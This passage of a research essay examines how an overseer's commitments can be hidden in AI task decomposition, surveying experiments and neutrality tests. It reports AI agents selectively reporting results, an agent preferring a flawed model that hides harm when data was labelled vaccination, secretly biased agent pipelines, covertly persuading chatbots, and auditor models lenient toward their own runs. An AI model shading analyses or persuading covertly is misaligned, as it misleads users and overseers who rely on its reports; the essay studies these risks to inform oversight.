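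Differences between the datasets don't explain much either. The largest difference between the sceptical persona and the fifth one was on the randomised trial, even though a trial leaves an analyst fewer choices than a survey of dozens of countries. The smallest was on the television question, where the estimates ranged from negative to positive and analysts had many choices to make. Alizadeh and colleagues also used the immigration data and still found no shift.

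Repeated search seems the most important difference. In the first round of the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs also got almost identical results. If the experiment had ended there, its conclusion would have been that belief alone has very little effect. Fitting many models isn't enough to make the results diverge. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, the Claude Code agents without a persona fitted 53 models each on average, and giving them a belief didn't change the estimates. But those agents wrote a plan first, although they went well beyond it. The agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues had to revise their approach nine times, and each time they could see which of their earlier models favoured their side.

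Which result an agent chooses to report also matters. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every model an agent ran, so their main measure couldn't detect selective reporting. They also compared agents assigned a belief with agents assigned none. If two opposing personas move the estimate equally far in opposite directions, that comparison captures only half of the gap between them.

Each round of the experiment by Miao and colleagues began with "Recall your perspective on this research question", and both personas told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible. A model could reasonably take this as a hint that the perspective should affect the analysis, though it is well short of an order to cheat. The convinced persona used by Bertran and colleagues was also unsubtle, describing the analysis as the last piece of evidence for a journal submission, but its prompt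 made the point only once. How much the repeated reminders weaken the result depends on whom the agent is supposed to represent, since a person with strong views on immigration doesn't need reminding of them.

The findings are compatible. Assigning a belief had little effect on an agent that worked towards a fixed target in one session, but a large effect on one that kept revising its work and was reminded of its results and its belief. Repeating the ten rounds without the reminders would show how much of the gap they caused.

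Alizadeh and colleagues also told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis. The share of its verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. Many of the original plans included a rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, more plans had no such rule, and nearly all the runs without one supported the hypothesis. Codex mostly ignored the instruction, and its supportive verdicts rose only from three to five. An instruction to select results isn't a belief, but the experiment shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on the rule for combining answers, which the copy at the root controls in an amplification tree.

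### Beliefs that nobody assigned

In all these experiments the agent may have been role-playing a belief it did not hold. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, show that a persona is an imperfect substitute for a belief. They gave seven models political personas and a questionnaire. Right-wing authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction, but left-wing libertarian cues moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economic questions. Two personas written as opposites may therefore differ in strength.

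Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, avoided the problem by using beliefs that models already have. Yang first asked four models which of several claims they thought more likely, then gave them artificial datasets that differed only in their labels. In one task, the agents judged whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The exposure was labeled as alcohol, as COVID-19 vaccination or left unnamed, but the numbers were the same and the correct analysis always showed harm.

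GLM-5.2 found harm in every run about alcohol and in 12% of the runs about vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 often fitted the correct statistical model and then kept working. After first fitting it, Opus ran about one more command on average when the exposure was labelled alcohol, and between four and five when it was labelled vaccination. In 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs, it ended up preferring a flawed model that hides part of the harm by adjusting for things that happen after the exposure. In a second dataset, where the exposure was harmless and the correct analysis showed no effect, Opus never preferred the flawed model under either label.

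Some of this scepticism is sensible, since anyone who found that vaccination nearly doubled the odds of throat cancer should suspect the data. But the user had asked what this dataset showed, and an agent could have replied that it showed harm and that there were good outside reasons to doubt the result. If the agent instead acts on its doubt by choosing a different statistical model, the user can't tell how much of the estimate reflects the data and how much reflects the agent's doubt.

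When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate, the gap between alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 percentage points to 72. It fell to 54 when the instructions also identified which variables came after the exposure. Even without these clarifications, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts didn't vary with the label in the medical task or in one about military forecasts, and varied only a little in one about election fraud. Yang found that it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results. Giving an agent discretion therefore doesn't inevitably cause the problem, and a tree run by a model like this one might have much less of it.

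### From a single agent to a tree

Each of these agents worked through its own analysis in sequence, with access to the question it was trying to answer, rather than as part of an amplification tree. An overseer at one node of a tree is in a fairly similar position, because in the 2018 scheme Hugh asks one subquestion at a time and sees the answer before writing the next. He can explore, by asking a follow-up if he dislikes an answer and stopping if he likes it, and he can select which answers to rely on at the end. With only a few exchanges, though, there may be little time for a gap to develop.

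A copy further down the task decomposition that can't see the root question has no unwelcome result to react to. The almost identical results in round one are encouraging because they suggest much of the bias in these experiments came from reacting to results.

However, hiding the root question from leaf agents to prevent bias may also leave them knowing too little to be useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a test in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but no one checked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

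The results from round one are also less encouraging about values than about facts. The personas in these experiments mostly concerned facts, such as whether immigration weakens support for welfare, and the agents had data to analyse. An agent can prefer a discount rate of 7% without searching through 100 models, so an experiment on time preference might well find the full gap in the first round.

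Several experiments have examined what happens when biased answers pass from one agent to another. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that communication between agents can more than triple the strength of stereotypes. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026), agents chose which of three people should get priority in situations such as organ transplants. Each agent in a chain of four saw the reasoning of those before it, and preferences generally became more extreme along the chain. Neither giving the agents different professions nor mixing two models stopped this. But the experiment counts any move away from an even three-way split as bias, so it can't distinguish prejudice from growing confidence in a good reason. The opening prompt also told agents to consider age, race and gender.

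In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict which students would fail a course, a task with known outcomes. One agent summarised patterns in the data, then another agent and a conventional statistical model each made predictions. If the two predictions disagreed, a judge agent decided. The researchers secretly instructed some or all of the agents to favour female students in borderline cases, and measured how much this changed the gap between male and female students' predicted failure rates.

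With Gemini 3 and the data on maths students, biasing one agent at a time shifted the difference by about 8, 10 and 1 percentage points. Biasing all three shifted it by 37, almost twice the sum. Wu and colleagues treat this as a general pattern, but for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate ones, and GPT-5.4 showed little bias in most conditions. The pipeline also did not make Gemini more biased than it would have been alone, since a single biased Gemini agent working alone shifted the difference by 39 points. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the fully biased pipeline was clearly less biased than one biased agent working alone.

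When only the predicting agent was biased, adding the statistical model and the judge reduced the shift by 74% on average. The statistical model is probably the reason, because the secret instructions couldn't affect it. The protection was weaker when every agent was biased, because more of the predictions disagreed and the judge who settled the disagreements had the same bias. In a tree of Hugh's copies, a copy of Hugh settles every disagreement, and he has no equivalent of the statistical model to consult on time preference.

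## Neutrality tests of deployed chatbots and how readers respond

Journalists, academics and AI companies have tested whether chatbots answer political questions neutrally. As far as outsiders know, none of these chatbots is an HCH tree or a product of iterated amplification, so a political lean in their answers isn't evidence about what task decomposition does. The tests are relevant to the other two parts of laundering, concealment and undue authority, because they show what kind of answer passes for neutral. Related experiments show how readers respond to a lean they don't know about.

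### Six models and 30 words

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six AI models political questions and limited their answers to 30 words. A reporter marked each answer by hand as left-leaning, right-leaning or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only the left-leaning side in half of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the rest.

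The Post asked every question five times and the shares stayed fairly stable, so chance doesn't explain the results. The scoring scheme is a bigger problem. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and few conservatives would recognise "yes" as their position. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the scheme counted this as balance. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A left-right score therefore can't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one that happens to suit the left.

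The results also depended heavily on the instructions. The LessWrong article *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a replication that got similar results with the Post's instructions and much lower ones without them. The last row of the table includes only questions that divide the parties, meaning that at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

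| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No special instructions, no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

None of the instructions were political, but one told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication found signs that the word "essay" prompted one-sided arguments, though the difference was within the margin of error.

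The lower figures are probably more realistic for people chatting with these models. The 30-word limit may be closer to conditions in an amplification tree, where subquestions often call for only a number or a single sentence. If a model gives balanced answers only when it has room for qualifications, splitting a task into subquestions with short answers could remove the balance, though nobody seems to have tested this.

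The replication also found that an answer can present both sides and still favour one. When the fringe questions were excluded, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81% of its answers, but 73% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left. Claude always gave both sides and showed such a preference in about 30% of its answers. AI models did this second round of scoring, and they may have leanings too.

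### How developers score their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most of that traffic has nothing to do with politics, so the figure isn't comparable with the Post's 80%. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) still refers to this evaluation and gives no newer score.

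*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's paired-prompt test. Each pair makes matching requests from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican. A grader model compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The grader separately records whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

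On 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The score measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, not whether a single answer is balanced. Only 35% of Sonnet 4.5's responses acknowledged opposing views. Anthropic has since reported higher scores. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% and 96% for two models in April, and in October the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026).

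In the 2025 test, Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with 92% of its even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. This suggests the grading was consistent, but two models with similar training could overlook the same slant. They could also make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

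A model can score highly and still have problems that outside reviewers find. At Anthropic's request, the Foundation for American Innovation examined Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 94%, and found that it was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. The softened arguments may be among the 6% it lost, or the grader may have missed them. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, describes a small independent test of newer models. Two judge models from other companies rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the margins of error run from 82% to 100%, so the test can't confirm or refute the 99% score.

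### Neutrality as equal approval

All these tests look for particular faults. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) instead defines a neutral answer. As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. The definition allows a neutral answer to change people's minds, which Stray thinks is essential because an AI system trained never to change minds would have to hide good arguments.

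In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formula. Two opposing groups give an answer approval scores s₁ and s₂, each between 0 and 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative would raise one group's score without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Suppose three answers score (0.80, 0.40), (0.66, 0.64) and (0.50, 0.50). The third has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both groups prefer the second. The second is the neutral answer because its gap is smaller than the first's.

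In a test of this definition of neutrality, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. The answers that most often qualified as neutral gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, but Grok's did not.

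One objection is that no neutral point exists. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that moderate opinions are political positions too, and that what seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another. Stray's definition avoids part of this problem by requiring an answer that both sides consider fair, which needn't be a midpoint between their policies. But somebody still has to decide which groups count as the sides and which questions are contested. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. "What are the costs and benefits of a tighter pollution limit?" sounds factual, so raters might never see it.

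### An answer that could pass every test

Here is a fictional answer based on the tree in which Hugh used a 3% discount rate and discarded the disputed study. It fits the Post's 30-word limit.

> Supporters note that the tighter limit would prevent about 20 deaths. Opponents note that it would cost $100 million for health benefits worth $82 million. Reasonable people weigh these differently.

The Post's reporter would mark this as giving both sides. OpenAI's grader would detect no personal opinion, charged language or refusal, and roughly equal space for supporters and opponents. In Anthropic's test, a user would ask for the best case for the limit and then the best case against it, and the model could write two equally thorough essays from the same figures. Raters on both sides might also approve of the original answer, because it states their position politely and they have never heard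 of the study.

Hannah's tree would have put 40 deaths and $165 million in the same sentences, which would have made the supporters' case much stronger. Anthropic's criteria include strength of evidence, but a grader who didn't already know about the study probably wouldn't notice that it was missing.

### Searches and sources

Research agents that search the web resemble amplification more closely than a chatbot answering from memory does. They split a request into searches and build an answer from what they find, so a political lean could enter through the queries they write or the sources they choose. No published study seems to have measured whether agents' queries lean politically.

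The developers' tests don't fill this gap. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. Anthropic found that two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time when asked about the US midterms, but these rates don't show which sources the models relied on.

The closest evidence comes from Japan, where Miyazaki and Hall collected 36,300 party recommendations from five models for invented voters. When a voter held left-leaning views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties had identical positions on the relevant issues. Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the information environment. If they are right, a model can steer people towards one party without preferring it, much as Hannah's tree could inherit a discount rate from somebody else's software. Consulting five models from different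 companies would also offer little protection if they all drew on the same material.

### Whether readers trust an AI answer more

Readers don't seem to automatically treat AI as neutral. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as drug imports. The researchers told some that an AI system had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no meaningful difference to this shift or to how accurate people thought the arguments were, although more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

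Many readers also notice a slant. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw popular models as left-leaning and that more of them trusted a model when it was prompted to be more neutral. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even over ones that matched their own party's views. People with that preference will tend to favor answers that look neutral, including the fictional one above.

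Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political message, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought AI had written it. Perhaps they suspect a human opponent, but not a machine, of having an agenda. The findings would fit the labelling experiment if most of its readers had no strong objection to the policies beforehand.

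Disclosing a chatbot's agenda has a clearer effect on readers than disclosing that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 British policy positions. Some first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and reproduced its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 percentage points or more on every issue. A simpler label had only a small effect.

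On conspiracy theories, however, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a warning didn't detectably make an AI system less persuasive. The system became much less persuasive only when the researchers told it to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. The two experiments may differ because of their subjects. A fact that refutes a conspiracy theory is just as good when it comes from an advocate, but on a policy question it makes sense to wonder what an advocate has left out. If so, disclosure should matter most for contested commitments, and hiding them should make an answer more influential.

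### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much chatbots influence people's views. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

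Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one conversation of open argument moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on users in ordinary life.

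The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the persuasive effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up. If the 21 points faded in the same proportion, about 3 would remain, which is still larger than the covert effect but by a much smaller margin.

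This is good evidence against the fear that a slanted chatbot will gradually convert its users, but it is less reassuring about amplification. The covert chatbot could argue its view only when its topic came up, and Financial Express reports that even politics, public policy and social issues combined made up only about 5.75% of US Claude conversations in one week of September 2026. A government that asks an amplified model about a pollution limit raises the topic itself. The participants also already had a view for the chatbot to argue against, whereas an official reading Hugh's answer probably has no view about the disputed study.

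Experiments may also need to measure decisions rather than attitudes. An official who reads that the benefits are worth $82 million can reject the rule without changing any opinion about regulation, discounting or standards of evidence, so surveys before and after would show no persuasion. To measure this harm, an experiment would have to give some officials Hugh's figures and others Hannah's, then compare their decisions on the rule.

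## Whether auditing the subquestions exposes the overseer's commitments

An auditor with access to Hugh's tree of subquestions can tell that he discarded a study, even though an official who reads only his final figures can't. An obvious remedy for laundering is therefore to have someone inspect the subquestions before anyone relies on the answer.

An auditor looking for the overseer's commitments can judge each subquestion or inference separately (a step check), or compare the result with those of other defensible decompositions or analyses to see how much it depends on the overseer's choices (a comparison check). Step checks are the natural place to start, because the point of splitting up a hard question is to get pieces small enough for someone to check.

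### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

In 2020, Ought had human judges check arguments one step at a time. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the evidence shown.

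The analysis covered 49 argument trees, 25 of them for false claims. A typical depth-two tree, which included both subclaims and quotations, had about four steps, and each step received seven or eight judgements. A tree passed only if every step did. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, while accuracy with the depth-two trees was 0.69.

Ought chose the settings behind the 0.69 accuracy figure after seeing the results. These settings determined which judge's estimate counted for each step and how high that estimate had to be. The 0.69 comes from using, in effect, the most sceptical judge and requiring an estimate of only 23%. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every tree. The best settings accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

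At a more lenient setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, but the second expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. Ought proposed letting critics object in their own words but hadn't yet tried it.

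An effect that Hugh leaves out of his tree is the same kind of gap. The film experiment was also easier than a policy audit would be, because experts were confident of the right answers and the judges had no strong opinions about the claims. Nobody can look up whether 7% is the right discount rate. A checker who agrees with Hugh will accept that step, while one who agrees with Hannah may reject it and therefore reject the whole tree.

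Requiring every step to pass also scales badly. If a checker wrongly rejects one sound step in 1,000, a sound tree with 1,000 steps passes 37% of the time. Developers would have to make the checks more lenient as trees grew, and more lenient checks are even less likely to reject a defensible choice.

### True steps in a misleading whole

More recent work on fact-checking shows that an account can mislead even when every piece of it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a language model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order, to imply a false chain of cause and effect. In one original summary, a man is violent before his partner leaves him and goes out with somebody else. The reordered version makes her outing look like the cause of his violence.

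They then tested automatic checkers on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A method that splits a text into single facts and verifies each one scored 50.45. The same language model scored 64.23 when it judged the text as a whole, the best result of any existing checker. That model is old and small by current standards, so a newer one would probably judge whole texts better. It is harder to see how a newer model would help with the single facts, because each of them is true. Zheng and colleagues improved on the fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events, but this works only for a kind of distortion that someone has anticipated.

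*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, argues that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than its premises support. Splitting a claim into true parts doesn't guarantee that readers will draw the right conclusion. In *RCMN* (2026), a benchmark of misleading public messages, models that saw a claim and its context could often recover how readers would interpret it, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when the message misled by leaving something out.

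### Faithful answers to slanted subquestions

Supporters of decomposition have another reason to trust the steps, because a model's written reasoning may be more faithful, meaning closer to how it reached its answer, when it works through subquestions than when it reasons freely. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single pass. In the other, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question.

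| | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions in one pass | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after the experimenters inserted a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The second row measures whether the model uses its reasoning. If a mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that reasoning. The third row tests for hidden influences, since the model never mentioned the user's suggestion as a reason. Subquestions alone gave no protection, and the model was more suggestible when it answered them in one pass. The protection seems to have come from the separate contexts, because a copy that never sees the suggestion can't follow it. These percentages come from one old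 model on four sets of questions with known answers, but the explanation should apply to newer models too.

However, Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected decomposition to reduce bias "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features", and in an amplification tree, the overseer writes the subquestions. When Hugh asks which studies are "reliable enough to use", he is asking for a verdict instead of a probability. A copy can answer faithfully, and the copy at the root can use that answer exactly as its reasoning describes, but the final result still depends on Hugh's threshold for reliability. A test for faithfulness would not detect this, because Hugh's reasoning did produce his answer.

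People often slant questions without meaning to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to choose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then write a search query about those effects. Participants tended to write queries about benefits if they expected benefits and about risks if they expected risks. The correlation was modest, at 0.34. Only 8% of participants said they were trying to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the correlation.

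In a further experiment, Leung and Urminsky secretly replaced people's queries about a food with a search for either its benefits or its risks. The two groups ended up with different beliefs but rated their results equally useful and relevant. Slanted questions to ChatGPT also shifted people's beliefs, even though its replies included points from the other side. An auditor who judges each answer by whether it fits the question would therefore tend to approve both versions. To notice the slant, the auditor would have to think of the question that the overseer didn't ask.

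### What reviewers let through

Two of the experiments that gave AI agents opposing beliefs included an audit of the agents' work. Miao and colleagues had an AI model from a different company review all 160 final reports, and it passed 137, or 86%. Its pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing personas on any of the four topics. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then judged 40 of the reports without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three reviewers judged each report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40.

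The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, and had to decide whether it contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. Their instructions added, "Choosing differently is not a problem." This is a sensible rule for a referee, but following it meant overlooking the choices through which the agents' beliefs affected the results, so the passes don't show that the reviewers were careless. Another AI agent had also repaired faulty statistical inference before the review, which contributed to the pass rate. A pass was not a very stable verdict either, since the average human reviewer passed 69% of the reports and the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on only 28 of the 40.

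An auditor may need more than a summary. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the code and intermediate results, and scored it on 13 aspects of method and reporting. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%. The table shows how often it rejected each persona's work.

| Persona | Share of runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Suspects the hypothesis is false | 21% |
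| Neutral | 23% |
| Convinced the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Told to search for the strongest support | 53% |
| Told to get support by any means and not to mention this | 57% |

The auditor was fairly good at catching misconduct. It often objected that the agents in the last two groups had searched through specifications or overstated their findings, which explains why the audit narrowed the gaps between personas without closing them. But it rejected sincere sceptics and sincere believers at almost the same rate. Hugh and Hannah are sincere, so an audit like this would probably treat them alike and leave their disagreement unchanged.

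An auditor may also be lenient toward work like its own. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit four models, including itself, and it rejected its own runs least often (18%, against 26% to 48% for the others), though it may have been the best analyst of the four. The problem would be worse in an amplification tree if copies of Hugh did the checking, because they would find his threshold for evidence reasonable.

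The reviewers lacked information that no single report contained. Miao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a description of an analyst's choices, whether the estimated effect of immigration would be positive or negative. Given one analysis of each kind, it could tell which was which about 92% of the time, but it had learned from thousands of other analyses of the same data. A reviewer with a single report can see that the analyst measured immigration as a stock, but would have to see the results with immigration measured as a flow to discover that using the stock makes a negative result much more likely.

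### Specification curves and the m-value

A specification curve shows that comparison. The analyst runs many defensible specifications, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks the choices that produced each estimate below it. Analysts traditionally list the specifications by hand, so the curve covers only the alternatives they think of.

Miao and colleagues built a specification curve from the logs of their AI agents. Their curve for the immigration question contains 4,392 specifications, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. Confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling, so a reader of any one report wouldn't have known that the choice of analysis mattered more.

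They also propose a number, the m-value (m for "multiverse"), that locates a reported result on such a curve. An ordinary p-value holds the analysis fixed and gives the probability that fresh data would produce a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis. Let t₀ be the reported result and T the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. Then:

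m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀)

The doubling accounts for the fact that a result can be unusual in either direction. If a report is an ordinary draw from the acceptable analyses, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 5% of ordinary reports will have an m-value below 0.05.

The hard part is drawing analyses at random from the acceptable ones, since people rarely record what they tried and abandoned. Miao and colleagues do it with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

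1. A language model reads the question and a description of the data, then writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one.
2. AI agents with each persona analyse the data many times over. For immigration, Miao and colleagues used the runs from their persona experiment and 20 more with the neutral persona.
3. The software logs every specification, including those the agent decided not to report.
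4. Other agents criticise, repair and review the specifications, and discard any with a major error. This reduced about 6,000 to 4,392.
5. The m-value of a published result is twice the share of the remaining specifications that are at least as far out on the same side.

The whole exercise cost about $100, and researchers can reuse the same specifications to test any number of published results on the question.

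Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses from 42 of the human teams in the immigration study. If these had been ordinary draws from the agents' distribution, about 5% would have fallen in its most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. One anti-immigration analysis found a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, so its p-value was extremely small, but its m-value was 0.03. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results.

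Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but the human teams could also have used good methods that the agents rarely tried. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that doesn't appear in the agents' set. The 897 analyses are also not independent, because each team contributed about 21 on average.

A comparison check can also remove suspicion from a result. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the study of football referees. The analysts were free to settle whatever the team had left unstated and to depart from the method where they thought it necessary. Their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, so the undocumented choices didn't matter much, at least for that analysis, which no step check could have established.

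### Who decides which analyses are plausible

An m-value has a definite meaning only after someone has specified which analyses count and how often each should appear. In Agentic Bootstrap, the language model that writes the personas, the agents that choose what to try, and the reviewers together make that decision. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the agents, personas and prompts. Bertran and colleagues make a similar point about their auditor, and warn that AI analysts may have "shared blind spots" from their training data.

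Miao and colleagues checked whether the choice of agent mattered by rebuilding the reference set with a model from another company. The two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results, but a set that flagged nothing would have agreed on more than 86%. Better evidence is that the two sets ranked the human results in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The m-values therefore probably don't depend on one model's quirks, though a blind spot shared by both models would produce the same agreement.

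When the agents share a blind spot, the m-value can mislead in two ways. If they all follow the conventions of one discipline, an analyst from another discipline will get a low m-value even if that analyst is right. If they share Hugh's commitment, his answer will look typical.

A more basic problem is that a low m-value flags only answers that are far from the others, so it misses a typical answer whose verdict changes under different assumptions. In the pollutant example, combining each of the five official discount rates in the earlier table, from 2% to 10%, with 40 deaths and with 20 gives ten analyses. Six of them are at or below Hugh's second answer, a benefit of $82 million, and five are at or above it, so its m-value is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the highest possible. Yet four of the ten reverse his verdict.

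The share of analyses that support each verdict would be more useful to an official. But that share depends on the list too:

| Discount rates on the list | Analyses in which the rule passes |
|---|---|
| 2%, 3%, 3.5%, 7% and 10% | 4 of 10 |
| 2%, 3%, 3.5% and 7% | 4 of 8 |
| 3% and 7% | 1 of 4 |
| 2%, 3% and 3.5% | 4 of 6 |

Every rate here has been official policy somewhere, so an auditor could report anything from 25% to 67% support and cite a respectable source for each figure. Whoever draws up the list makes the same kind of choice as the overseer, but if the list is published, readers can see what the auditor varied and critics can add to it.

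### Auditing the pollutant trees

Suppose an auditor gives each step of Hugh's second tree to a separate checker. The 3% rate passes, because US guidance allows it, and so does the $10 million value for a prevented death. The checker who gets the disputed study knows that specialists disagree about it and accepts that a careful person might leave it out. The sums are correct. Hannah's tree passes the same audit, although it leads to the opposite recommendation. The checkers would have caught an invented study or an arithmetic error, but their work does not expose the commitment that decided the verdict.

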